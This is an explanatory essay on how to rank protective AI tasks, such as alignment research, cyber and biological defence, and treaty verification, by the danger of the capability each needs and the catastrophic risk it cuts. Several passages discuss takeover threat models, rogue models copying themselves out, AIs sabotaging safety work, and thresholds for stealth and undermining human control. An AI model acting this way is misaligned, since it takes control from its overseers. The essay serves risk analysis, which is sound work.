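# Ranking protective AI tasks by the danger of the capability they need and by how much catastrophic risk they cut

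## What is being ranked, and why two measures are needed

A protective task is a job that people give to AI systems because it should lower the chance or scale of a catastrophe. A few already exist in modest form. For example, AI systems monitor the written reasoning of other AI systems for signs of cheating. Others are still proposals, such as an automated arms inspector that rival states would all trust. Money, researchers and computing power are scarce, so someone has to decide which tasks come first. The tasks differ widely in how capable an AI they need and in how much good they would do if they worked.

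Most of the candidates appear in two essays of March 2025. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote one of them, on what he calls "AI for AI safety". The other is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The main candidates are these:

- In alignment research, AI systems would help work out how to make more capable AI systems behave as intended. Once they do the research themselves, from the first idea to the reading of the results, people call it automated alignment research.
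- In cyber defence, they would find and repair weaknesses in software, which would make it harder for a thief to steal an AI model or for a rogue model to copy itself out of its developer's computers.
- In biological defence, they would help stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses, detect outbreaks early, and speed up tests and vaccines.
- In verification, they would check that states or companies are keeping an agreement, without leaking the secrets they see along the way.
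- Forecasting and negotiation tools would warn decision-makers of what is coming and search for deals that every side prefers to having none.

### The basic terms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or disempowers people on a vast scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI. Existential risk is narrower. Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), and his later paper *Existential Risk* defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out early or permanently lose most of its chance of a desirable future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered. The choice between the two ideas can change a ranking, because someone who counts recoverable disasters has more reason to favour biological and cyber defence than someone who counts only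 existential ones.

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues aims of its own, and the worst fear is that it might take power from people and keep it. Misuse is a separate worry, because even a perfectly obedient system can help a terrorist.

A skill or tool is dual use when it serves attackers as well as defenders. An AI that finds a flaw in a hospital's software so that the hospital can fix it could find the same flaw for a blackmailer. Who gains more depends on who holds the tool and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort defenders need to counter a given amount of effort by attackers. Bostrom regarded developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. A related current idea is differential access, which means giving trusted defenders a capability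 earlier or more fully than everyone else.

Both measures in the ranking depend on a task's required capability, which is the least skill, breadth and autonomy an AI system needs to do the task well enough to matter. That level depends on how much help counts as enough. Carlsmith points out that AI systems already help with alignment in small ways, by grading outputs during training or labelling the artificial neurons inside a model. He also imagines systems that run the whole research process. If the small jobs turn out to be enough, the required capability of alignment research is low and already available, but if AI must run the whole process, the required capability is far higher and the risk profile is very different.

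Capability danger is the harm a system with the required capability could do if someone misused it or if it pursued its own aims. It depends on what the system can do, even if the task itself looks harmless. For example, if drafting good treaties takes a model that could also manipulate the negotiators, the capability danger of a negotiation assistant includes the harm it could do through manipulation, even if it only drafts treaties.

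Strategic payoff is the cut in catastrophic risk that comes from doing the task, compared with what would have happened anyway. If companies would sell a tool next year regardless, a special effort to build it gets credit only for the time it saves. Forethought expects that to be a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for some neglected ones. Even a short lead could matter a lot if it puts a defence in place before the threat arrives. Non-AI bottlenecks also limit payoff. These are steps that better AI does not speed up, such as manufacturing, installing patches or winning political consent.

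### How a single measure misleads

If a funder ranked tasks only by how much catastrophic risk they cut, the top of the list would be jobs for the most powerful system anyone could imagine, because a more powerful system can do more of everything, including protection. Bostrom reached roughly this result in 2002. He named superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that it could advise on policy and would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive self-replicating nanomachines and the defences against them. He granted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them at some point anyway.

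Much depends on that last step, and it is shaky. Facing a danger in twenty years differs from facing it now if people spend those years learning how to control it. A list that records only payoff cannot show this difference.

Military enforcement is a more recent case. Carlsmith lists it among the ways AI might help restrain reckless AI development, and adds in a footnote that it is one of the scariest applications. The benefit could be very large, since it might stop a dangerous project. But an AI that can shut down a well-defended project by force could also help a small group seize a country.

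Ranking by danger alone has the opposite problem. A route-planning app and a sealed program that only proves theorems its owners chose beforehand would both rank highly because they threaten nobody, but they would barely change the chance of catastrophe.

It is also easy to make a harmless task sound protective, because nearly every useful product can be linked to lower existential risk by some chain of effects. Forethought gives the example of AI that raises crop yields, which would lower existential risk if food shortages make war more likely and war makes an existential catastrophe more likely. That may well be true, but a funder who accepted every such argument would no longer be ranking tasks. Forethought guesses that the top priorities are applications closer to the danger, which help people see a threat, agree on a response or carry it out.

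Both measures are also needed because they tend to rise together. The skills that make an AI a good defender often make it a threat too. If the two measures were perfectly correlated, a given cut in risk would require the same amount of danger whichever task was chosen, and the only decision left would be how much danger to accept. A ranking is useful to the extent that tasks depart from this pattern.

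### The two-axis chart

Placing capability danger on the horizontal axis and strategic payoff on the vertical axis gives a chart with four corners.

| | Low capability danger | High capability danger |
|---|---|---|
| High strategic payoff | Tasks to do first, if there are any | Tasks that could prevent a catastrophe or cause one, such as military enforcement of limits on AI |
| Low strategic payoff | Harmless tasks that change little, such as route planning | Tasks that add danger for little return |

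One task that plausibly belongs in the bottom right corner is deploying well-behaved AIs throughout the economy. Carlsmith notes that competition from these AIs would leave less money and influence for rogue AIs to pick up. He doubts that safety efforts can add much here, because businesses will deploy such systems for profit anyway. The systems must also be capable enough to compete with a rogue AI.

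The hard decisions are about tasks in the top right corner, which would cut a lot of risk but need dangerous capabilities. Such a task might deserve an early start under heavy safeguards, or a long wait, or a refusal. Much depends on whether the capability it needs can become less dangerous, which would move the task to the left. That danger depends partly on the surrounding world, so a system that could do great harm today may be able to do less once people have hardened their computer networks and improved their monitoring. A task can also move down, because doing it cuts less risk when somebody else is about to do it anyway.

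The chart is imprecise because its axes have no agreed units and its danger axis combines skill, breadth and autonomy into one number. Most tasks are better drawn as blurred areas than as points, because the estimates are rough and the same task can have modest and ambitious versions.

### From differential development to many small tasks

The idea of choosing which technologies arrive first predates the AI systems it is now applied to. Bostrom came to it in 2002 because he doubted that bans would work. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with self-replicating weapons even one breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies are developed and in what order. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that reduce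 the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Two decades later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the proposal into a tool for research funders and regulators. They cite climate policy as a precedent, because governments bring low-emission technologies forward to limit a known harm. They distinguish defensive technologies from safety technologies, which make a risky technology less hazardous, and from substitutes, which replace it. For the approach to be useful in practice, they write, people must be able to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they conclude that both are "sometimes viable". A ranking of protective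 tasks depends on the same two conditions, so claims about its usefulness should be equally modest.

In the years between, some AI researchers looked for a pivotal act, a single action that ends the period in which someone could cause an AI catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, explained why in a fundraising post, MIRI (2017), reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Such a future needs a stable period in which people can think without time pressure. Stability requires ending the acute danger, which in turn requires some new technology. The institute thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was a general AI working on a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

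From this it concluded that developers should build a system with the "bare minimum of capabilities" for ending the danger, because every additional capability makes alignment harder. This is an early example of using the two measures together, with developers requiring the largest reduction in risk and then looking for the least capable system that can achieve it. Even that system could be very dangerous. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, as willing to accept a powerful AI that performs such a task if its chance of killing more than a billion people is below fifty percent, a position that makes sense only if the default outcome is expected to be worse.

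According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, discussion of pivotal acts increased after 2020, and objections followed. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agreed that humanity should make a large change of course to become safer, but he objected to getting the whole change from one person, institution or AI system. He argued that merely being an organisation willing to take such a step has harmful side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act.

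Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also distrusted concentrated power. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence over offence without relying on a central authority. His candidates included sturdier infrastructure, faster vaccines and more secure software. He admitted that some technologies could be both offensive and defensive, and that some shift from one to the other over time.

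In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin addressed the criticism he found most compelling, which was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years beyond that, defences will not be ready and somebody must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer was legal liability, but if something stronger was needed, he favoured having a way to cut the computing power available worldwide by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. A programme built around defence may therefore still need a way to delay dangerous work, which is a reason to take verification seriously as a protective task.

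The two essays of 2025 apply this idea to work that AI systems can do. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps build more capable AI faster. In the other, people get better at making the next systems safe, judging how risky those systems are, and holding back when necessary, with help from AI they can already use safely. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it. No single contribution has to be decisive, and he calls the sum of many contributions a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

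Forethought emphasizes timing, and focuses more on speeding up good tools than on slowing down bad ones. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains that one team can speed up a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas a delay fails as soon as another developer does the work instead. It also acknowledges that some protective work could speed up dangerous AI. Negotiation tools are peripheral to AI progress, but methods for automating one field of research may also help automate others. If protective work does speed up dangerous AI, that harm should be subtracted from its estimated payoff.

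### Whether the best corner is empty

A long list of small tasks does not guarantee that any of them falls in the top left corner. Carlsmith calls the range in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but cannot disempower humanity a sweet spot. Let *H* be the level of capability at which AI starts to help greatly, and *D* the level at which it could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place. A sweet spot exists only if *H* is lower than *D*. How long it lasts depends on the gap between *H* and *D* and on how fast capabilities grow, so a narrow sweet spot might pass before anyone could use it. Better safeguards widen the gap by raising *D*.

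Carlsmith does not claim to know that the gap exists, and he allows that *D* might even come first. Rogero (2025) argues against such a gap for alignment research in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*.

*H* may differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests that helping people coordinate may take less capability than doing alignment research, so some tasks could have a sweet spot while others have none. His definition of the sweet spot covers only what AIs might choose to do to humanity, but capability danger also includes misuse. A system with no chance of taking over the world may still be able to help someone design a virus, so the top left corner could be empty even if the sweet spot is real.

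## What existing rankings have measured

None of the main published lists scores tasks on both the danger of the capability they need and how much catastrophic risk they cut. Most do not rank their items. They group promising uses of AI under a few headings, name one or two favourites, and cover the dangers in a paragraph or a footnote. Only one list of protective work gives each item a numerical score, but it ranks research areas for funding and does not score the harm that the work could do.

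### Experts rating research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the list with numbers. For it, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 of them did so. Each expert rated only familiar areas, by saying on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements:

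- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

Multiplying the two averages gives a score called promise, which can reach 25. For example, nine experts rated the monitoring of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Their ratings averaged 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, giving a promise score of 19.7, the fourth highest.

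Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second (20.22), and tests for deception and related behaviour came third (20.19). Tests of hacking ability came fifth. The top of the list is therefore mostly work that measures danger, which can lower risk only if somebody acts on the measurements.

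Promise differs from strategic payoff in several ways. The importance statement is about fully solving a problem, while the tractability statement is only about making measurable progress, so their product does not estimate how much risk $10 million would remove. The scale also does not measure the size of a reduction. Two experts could both strongly agree that an area would cut the risk significantly, even if one expects a cut of a tenth and the other a cut of half. Finally, a threshold of 100 deaths includes many accidents that would not count as catastrophic in the sense used here.

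The numbers are also fragile. Only three experts rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise score would have dropped to about 19.8 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and advise readers to treat the results as directional. Two of the fifteen areas on their shortlist also have tractability scores below the minimum of 4 they set.

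The ranking depends on the budget in the question as much as on the sample. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score is about 13. Stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Both are central problems in cyber defence, but they rank low because the experts doubted that $10 million would make much progress on them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting several years for security work of this kind. A government with a large budget should not use the promise score to decide what to work on first.

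Capability danger comes up only in a comment from one respondent, who worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build dual-use capabilities, and that this might cancel out the safety benefit. The questionnaire had no scale for this danger, so if the respondent is right, the area's score omits it. The survey also excluded governance and policy work and favoured measures on or close to the model itself, so defences outside the model, such as pathogen detection, are not ranked.

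Even so, most expert overviews offer less. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier descriptions of the field, including the 2025 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, do not rank research directions. An agreed agenda can build support for a whole field, but it does little to help a funder decide what to drop.

Other experts have ranked the threats. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants considered 24 risks from AI and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of them. The risks they considered most important included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, the centralisation of power and false information.

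The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is far easier to reach, since a single very severe hurricane can do that much damage. A ranking of threats also gives only an upper limit on payoff, because a task cannot remove more risk than the threat poses. The experts also estimated the risk that would remain after practical countermeasures, which comes closer to measuring payoff. They judged that several risks would still have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but this does not show how much any one countermeasure would contribute.

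In a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens put most weight on how few people already work on something. This affects strategic payoff because an extra project usually adds less in a crowded field. He favoured lobbying for AI safety laws over technical research, which he thought had much more money. He also favoured it over policy research, citing an estimate that governance researchers outnumber advocates three to one. But he excluded technical research before comparing individual projects, partly because other people knew that field better, so his choice is weak evidence that automated alignment research should rank low.

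### Lists of jobs for AI systems

Carlsmith and Forethought come closer to the question, because they list jobs that AI systems could do. Carlsmith sorts his by three "security factors", abilities he thinks civilisation needs to reach superintelligence safely.

The first is safety progress, the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Here he includes automated alignment research and hardening the world against rogue AIs through measures such as better cybersecurity, detection of rogue activity, tools that block manipulation, and defences against biological weapons. Risk evaluation covers designing and running tests, preparing a system's safety case (a structured argument that it is safe enough to use), and forecasting. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when necessary. AI could advise decision-makers, negotiate, monitor agreements and help enforce them. He adds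 that AI could speed up brain research that might eventually produce enhanced human researchers.

He gives only a rough order. He considers automated alignment research the most important application, and he thinks general improvements to prosperity and institutions are too diffuse to be a focus for safety work.

Carlsmith's case for putting alignment research first depends on which of his two feedback loops runs faster. If AI speeds up capabilities research while alignment research still moves at the speed of human researchers, safety will probably fall behind unless people hold development back for a long time. Carlsmith thinks a long, worldwide pause would be hard to achieve, so he wants alignment research to speed up as well. Someone who thought such a pause was achievable could accept most of this argument and still put treaty verification first. Carlsmith also regards restraint as extremely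 important, even if automated alignment research works.

He discusses danger in his essay as an objection to the whole approach, namely that there may be no sweet spot. He adds that the dangerous options open to an AI might differ between applications. A danger score is based on the same idea, but he does not compare his applications by danger.

Forethought lists nine applications in three clusters:

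- Epistemic tools help people understand their situation. They include AI forecasting, fact-checking and help with philosophical questions.
- Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements. They include automated negotiation, treaty verification, and monitoring that reveals dangerous activity without exposing everything else.
- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular threats. They include automated AI safety research, information security, and systems that screen for or detect pandemic pathogens.

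Forethought does not rank the clusters or the applications inside them. It suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on such tools in general, and that more than half might do so later.

It does discuss danger for one cluster. Coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or could commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them. These dangers are serious, though the tasks can sound harmless. But because the discussion covers only one cluster, readers can't use it to compare all nine applications.

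Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote the list with Owen Cotton-Barratt, described the risk-targeted tools on a podcast as "sort of a cop-out cluster". The reasoning is that people who already work on something important should look for ways to automate it, so the cluster reflects the priorities people already had. Alignment research, information security and pathogen monitoring may deserve their places on the list, but their inclusion is little new evidence that they do.

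The same conversation includes judgements about the tasks' benefits that the list leaves out. Vaintrob repeatedly worried that people would not adopt epistemic and negotiation tools, however good they were. Her interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that people concerned about existential risk could add much to cybersecurity, because AI companies would spend billions on it anyway. She replied that governments and biology companies were investing too little. Each of these points could greatly change a task's rank.

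Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) extends the epistemic and coordination clusters. It describes 19 tools in five loose groups, such as software that traces where a claim came from and systems that check compliance with a deal without revealing confidential data. It has no separate group for alignment, cyberdefence or biodefence, and it does not rank the tools. Its purpose is to help people picture such tools and encourage builders to make them.

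### Wentworth's objection to the categories

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in the comments under Carlsmith's essay that its categories describe the debate about AI safety more than the problem itself. He mainly meant the essay's three core objections to relying on AI for safety work, which are that people may be unable to tell whether the work is any good, that power-seeking AIs may sabotage it, and that AIs able to do it may also be able to take over.

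Wentworth agreed that the objections he hears tend to fall into these groups. But he thought patterns in a debate mostly reflect social dynamics and are only loosely connected to how future AIs will behave. He pointed out that Carlsmith had asked what the main objections were instead of how the approach might fail or where its bottlenecks were. He acknowledged that a map of the debate can still help people communicate.

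He also questioned the security factors. Companies differ in how capable an AI they can safely handle, and humanity's survival depends on all of them, so it is unclear whose safety progress the scheme tracks. He accepted risk evaluation as a separate category, because finding out about a danger differs from acting on it. He suggested that separating safety progress from capability restraint would make sense if most measures affected only one of them, but he thought that was false.

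Carlsmith conceded that his essays risked being too anchored on the existing debate, and that it is generally better to discuss ways of failing than objections. But he took much of the criticism to be about wording, and asked which substantive considerations he had missed. On the security factors, he replied that an earlier essay had named complications such as the number of companies involved, which he had left out for simplicity. He still found it natural to think of risk as rising with AI capabilities and of safety as having to keep up. He did not see how the other ways of dividing up the variables that Wentworth had mentioned would help.

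Carlsmith's defence is reasonable for an introductory essay, but the overlap Wentworth points out is a problem for a ranking. Carlsmith files cybersecurity under safety progress, but Forethought expects strong information security to make it easier for developers to agree not to race, which is a form of restraint. Carlsmith himself notes that testing whether a model is dangerous overlaps with alignment research. A funder who compared whole categories could count the same work twice. It is safer to score individual tasks and use the categories only as headings.

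### Ordering by time and by what AI can already do

In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the order in which technologies arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive.

IFP chose projects that the market is unlikely to produce by default, that people could finish or fully set up by 2030, and that matter more because AI is advancing quickly. They include repairing widely used open-source code on a large scale, finding new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in samples, and building hardware that lets others verify how AI chips are being used. Others are science projects with no obvious connection to catastrophe. IFP thinks differential technological development neglects the cost of slow progress, and cites missing medical technologies, such as better vaccines, that together could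 save about 3.6 million lives a year. Because IFP counts benefits beyond strategic payoff, a project's inclusion does not show that it would cut catastrophic risk.

The most useful part of the foreword for a ranking is its comparison of cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, defenders can quickly deploy the same AI capabilities that attackers use, so speeding up defence may be enough. Parts of biology seem to favour attackers, and new defences are slow to deploy compared with how fast the worst pandemics spread. IFP therefore wants to speed up biological defences and restrict some dangerous capabilities, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen sequences and customers.

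IFP recommends waiting on some tasks. It judged that mathematically proving all critical infrastructure software secure would be extremely expensive with the AI of the time, but might suddenly become affordable as models improved. Until then, it proposed measuring progress and speeding up government procurement so that new software would not sit unused. A low rank may therefore mean that a task should be done later, and preparations for it can start well before then.

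Sorting domains separately by their offence-defence balance does not account for attackers switching between them. If an attacker needs to win in only one domain, a strong defence in another may add little. As a rough judgement, biology currently seems to favour attackers strongly and software somewhat less, while it is unclear which side persuasion favours. If this is right, further work on software security could reduce risk less than its record of success suggests, because a determined attacker could turn to biology.

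*We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* orders safety work by how capable an AI it needs. It predicts that AIs will be able to take over much of the technical work on testing and monitoring before they can help much with threat modelling (working out how a catastrophe could happen). It recommends using the earliest AIs that can help with each kind of work, because waiting delays safety progress and leaves the next system less safe than it could have been.

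This ordering by required capability is the closest thing in these sources to a ranking by danger, but a more capable AI isn't always more dangerous. A job might require a highly skilled AI but give it few ways to cause harm, while a modest system might do a lot of harm if it had the passwords to a power grid. Scoring research areas by how easily AI could automate them would have the same limit, because the scores would show when AI can help but not what else it could do.

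*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* adds criteria for choosing among alignment problems. One is how directly the research addresses the problem that needs solving. For example, if the worry is that an AI secretly pursues its own aims, researchers could try to make the whole system far more resistant to hostile inputs, or they could find the parts that represent its aims and make those robust. If AI sped up both projects equally, the narrower one would probably finish much sooner. Another criterion is how legible the problem is to AI companies, because a company is unlikely to devote computing power to a problem whose importance it does not see.

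### The lists side by side

| List | What is on it | How the authors ordered it | Capability danger | Strategic payoff | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 105 areas of technical research | Importance times tractability | No score | Partial score, through importance | Yes |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 24 risks from AI | Expert judgement of each risk | No score for tasks | Size of the threats only | Yes |
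| Dickens | Human projects in AI policy and animal welfare | Mainly neglect; four top ideas in no order | No score | Argument, no score | A few rough estimates |
| Carlsmith | Jobs for AI | Three factors, with alignment research first | Discussion, no score | Argument, no score | No |
| Forethought, 2025 list | Nine AI applications | Three clusters, no order | Discussion of coordination tools | Argument, no score | None for single tasks |
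| Forethought, 2026 sketches | 19 AI tools | Five clusters, no order | No score | Description, no score | No |
| IFP | Projects in security and science | Selection criteria and timing | Discussion by domain | Argument, no score | None for single tasks |
| *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* | Kinds of AI safety work | How early AI can do them | Required capability only | Argument, no score | No |

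Carlsmith, Forethought and IFP all include work on making AI safe, cyber defence, pathogen detection and some way of verifying agreements or the use of AI chips. This overlap is a good reason to examine those tasks first, but it is weaker evidence than three independent endorsements would be. Carlsmith thanks Cotton-Barratt for discussion and says the Forethought piece takes a view quite similar to his own. He and IFP both place their proposals close to Buterin's defensive acceleration.

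The clearest disagreement is over alignment research. Carlsmith puts it first, Forethought lists it as one of nine items, and the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed preferred testing and monitoring to several well-known alignment methods. One such method, in which people use weaker AIs to help train stronger ones step by step, scored 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability. However, the experts were judging what $10 million could buy, while Carlsmith is imagining a far larger supply of AI labour. If that labour arrives and works well, some areas that looked too hard in the survey could become tractable.

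Some disagreement comes from who is doing the ranking, since two organizations could agree on every estimate of risk and still start with different tasks. A careful AI company in a race with reckless rivals can cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, or leave the lead to someone worse by moving too slowly. It may gain most from protecting its models against theft and from demonstrations that convince its rivals of the danger. A charity has no models to protect and may do more good by paying for pathogen detection that no company would fund.

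## How to score the danger of the capability a task needs

None of the published lists gives each task a danger score. But AI companies have spent several years describing which abilities would make a model dangerous, and anyone scoring tasks can borrow those descriptions. The scoring has five steps:

1. Split a broad label, such as "biological defence", into tasks small enough to score.
2. State the least version of each task that would still matter.
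3. Estimate the skill this version needs, from the length of the work and the success rate it requires.
4. Ask what else a system with that skill could do, and score misuse by people separately from harmful action by the AI itself.
5. Subtract what people can already get, so that only added danger counts.

### Describing the task

A task label is too broad if two people can agree on it while picturing very different systems. "AI for biological defence" covers software that uses statistics to look for unusual clusters of illness in hospital records, and also software that designs new antibodies. The antibody software needs knowledge of proteins that might also help someone design a toxin. A task is small enough when you can state in one sentence what the system receives, what it produces and who acts on the result, such as "an AI reads anonymised hospital records every night and sends unusual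 clusters to an epidemiologist".

The danger score is based on the least capable version of a task that would still be useful, because a more ambitious description inflates the score. Suppose the hospital software would be worth having if it caught half of all unusual outbreaks a week before doctors did. Scoring it as a system that predicts every outbreak would count skill it does not need. The payoff score has to use the same version as the danger score. Otherwise a task could be rated low on danger for a modest version and high on payoff for an ambitious one. For some tasks people disagree about the minimum, such as how capable an AI must be before people can hand safety research over to it.

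### Estimating the skill

Researchers often measure an AI agent's skill by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that the length of task agents complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every seven months. At that pace, agents would go from one-hour to eight-hour tasks in three doublings, or about 21 months.

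The success rate a task needs can matter as much as its length. A program that suggests possible software flaws can be wrong half the time and still be useful if a quick test confirms or rejects each suggestion. An arms inspector that wrongly accused a state half the time would be worse than no inspector. Errors also build up over long jobs. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. An easy way to check the work therefore lowers the capability the task needs, and often the danger too.

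Attackers may need less reliability than defenders. A hacker who can keep retrying needs only one success, so an AI system that is too unreliable to protect a hospital's network might still be good enough to break into it.

Skill estimates also go out of date. Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models available by January 2026 on hacking exercises. The models quickly solved the easy and medium ones, failed those that needed long planning, and rarely recovered from a first mistake. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The two assessments used different tests, so they do not measure exactly how much skill increased. But a skill estimate should carry a date, and the scorer should redo it when a much stronger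 model appears.

### Capability thresholds and tripwires

The fourth step needs a list of dangerous capabilities to check for. The best available lists are the capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are the policies AI companies use to manage severe risks from their most advanced models. A capability threshold describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones.

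Early frameworks gave little explanation of how companies had chosen their thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the reasoning. A tripwire capability is one that should trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. He looked for capabilities that AI might have fairly soon, that had a plausible path to harm, and that would need safeguards that are hard to put in place. The harm also had to carry a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. He arrived at six tripwires, and later frameworks cover many of the same capabilities.

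| Danger | Karnofsky, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Guides a non-expert to a catastrophic weapon, or greatly helps a moderately resourced state | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or makes a biological threat without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps people with basic training make existing kinds, or replaces rare experts in making new kinds |
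| Cyberattacks | Greatly helps a moderately resourced state, or speeds up the discovery or use of valuable flaws | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No separate threshold |
| Persuasion | Makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Outside the framework | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | No separate threshold |
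| AI research | Automates it or speeds it up dramatically | High: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: improves itself with fully automated research | Speeds up AI progress substantially, or automates any Google team that improves AI | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |
| Undermining human control | No separate tripwire | Under study, with no threshold yet | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule it out | Could commit sabotage, given heavy reliance and wide access |

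The table's entries come from Karnofsky's paper, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The scorer takes the skill estimate from the third step and notes for each row whether a system with that skill would be well below the threshold, near it or past it.

The thresholds are not on a common scale. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which differs from Karnofsky's threshold. The lists of thresholds also change. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, a few months after Karnofsky proposed a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

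None of the four lists has a separate threshold for helping a small group seize power, the danger Forethought raised about coordination tools. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A scorer should therefore add a row for any danger the companies have left out.

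Sometimes the available tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, or "tripwire". Karnofsky suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. One example is having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model fails much easier tests, that is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes the limit eval, no practical test can reassure developers, and they should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the ability.

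OpenAI acted on a similar principle with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, and it paused any internal work with the model if that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating less than a month later. The equivalent for a ranking is to record a range and use its upper end until better evidence arrives.

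### From capability to risk

Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could help cause a certain harm, but not how likely that harm is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might state that a model must add no more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

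Risk thresholds are better in principle because risk is what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, since there is no long record of AI catastrophes to count. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Companies have barely begun to define risk thresholds. All twelve in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

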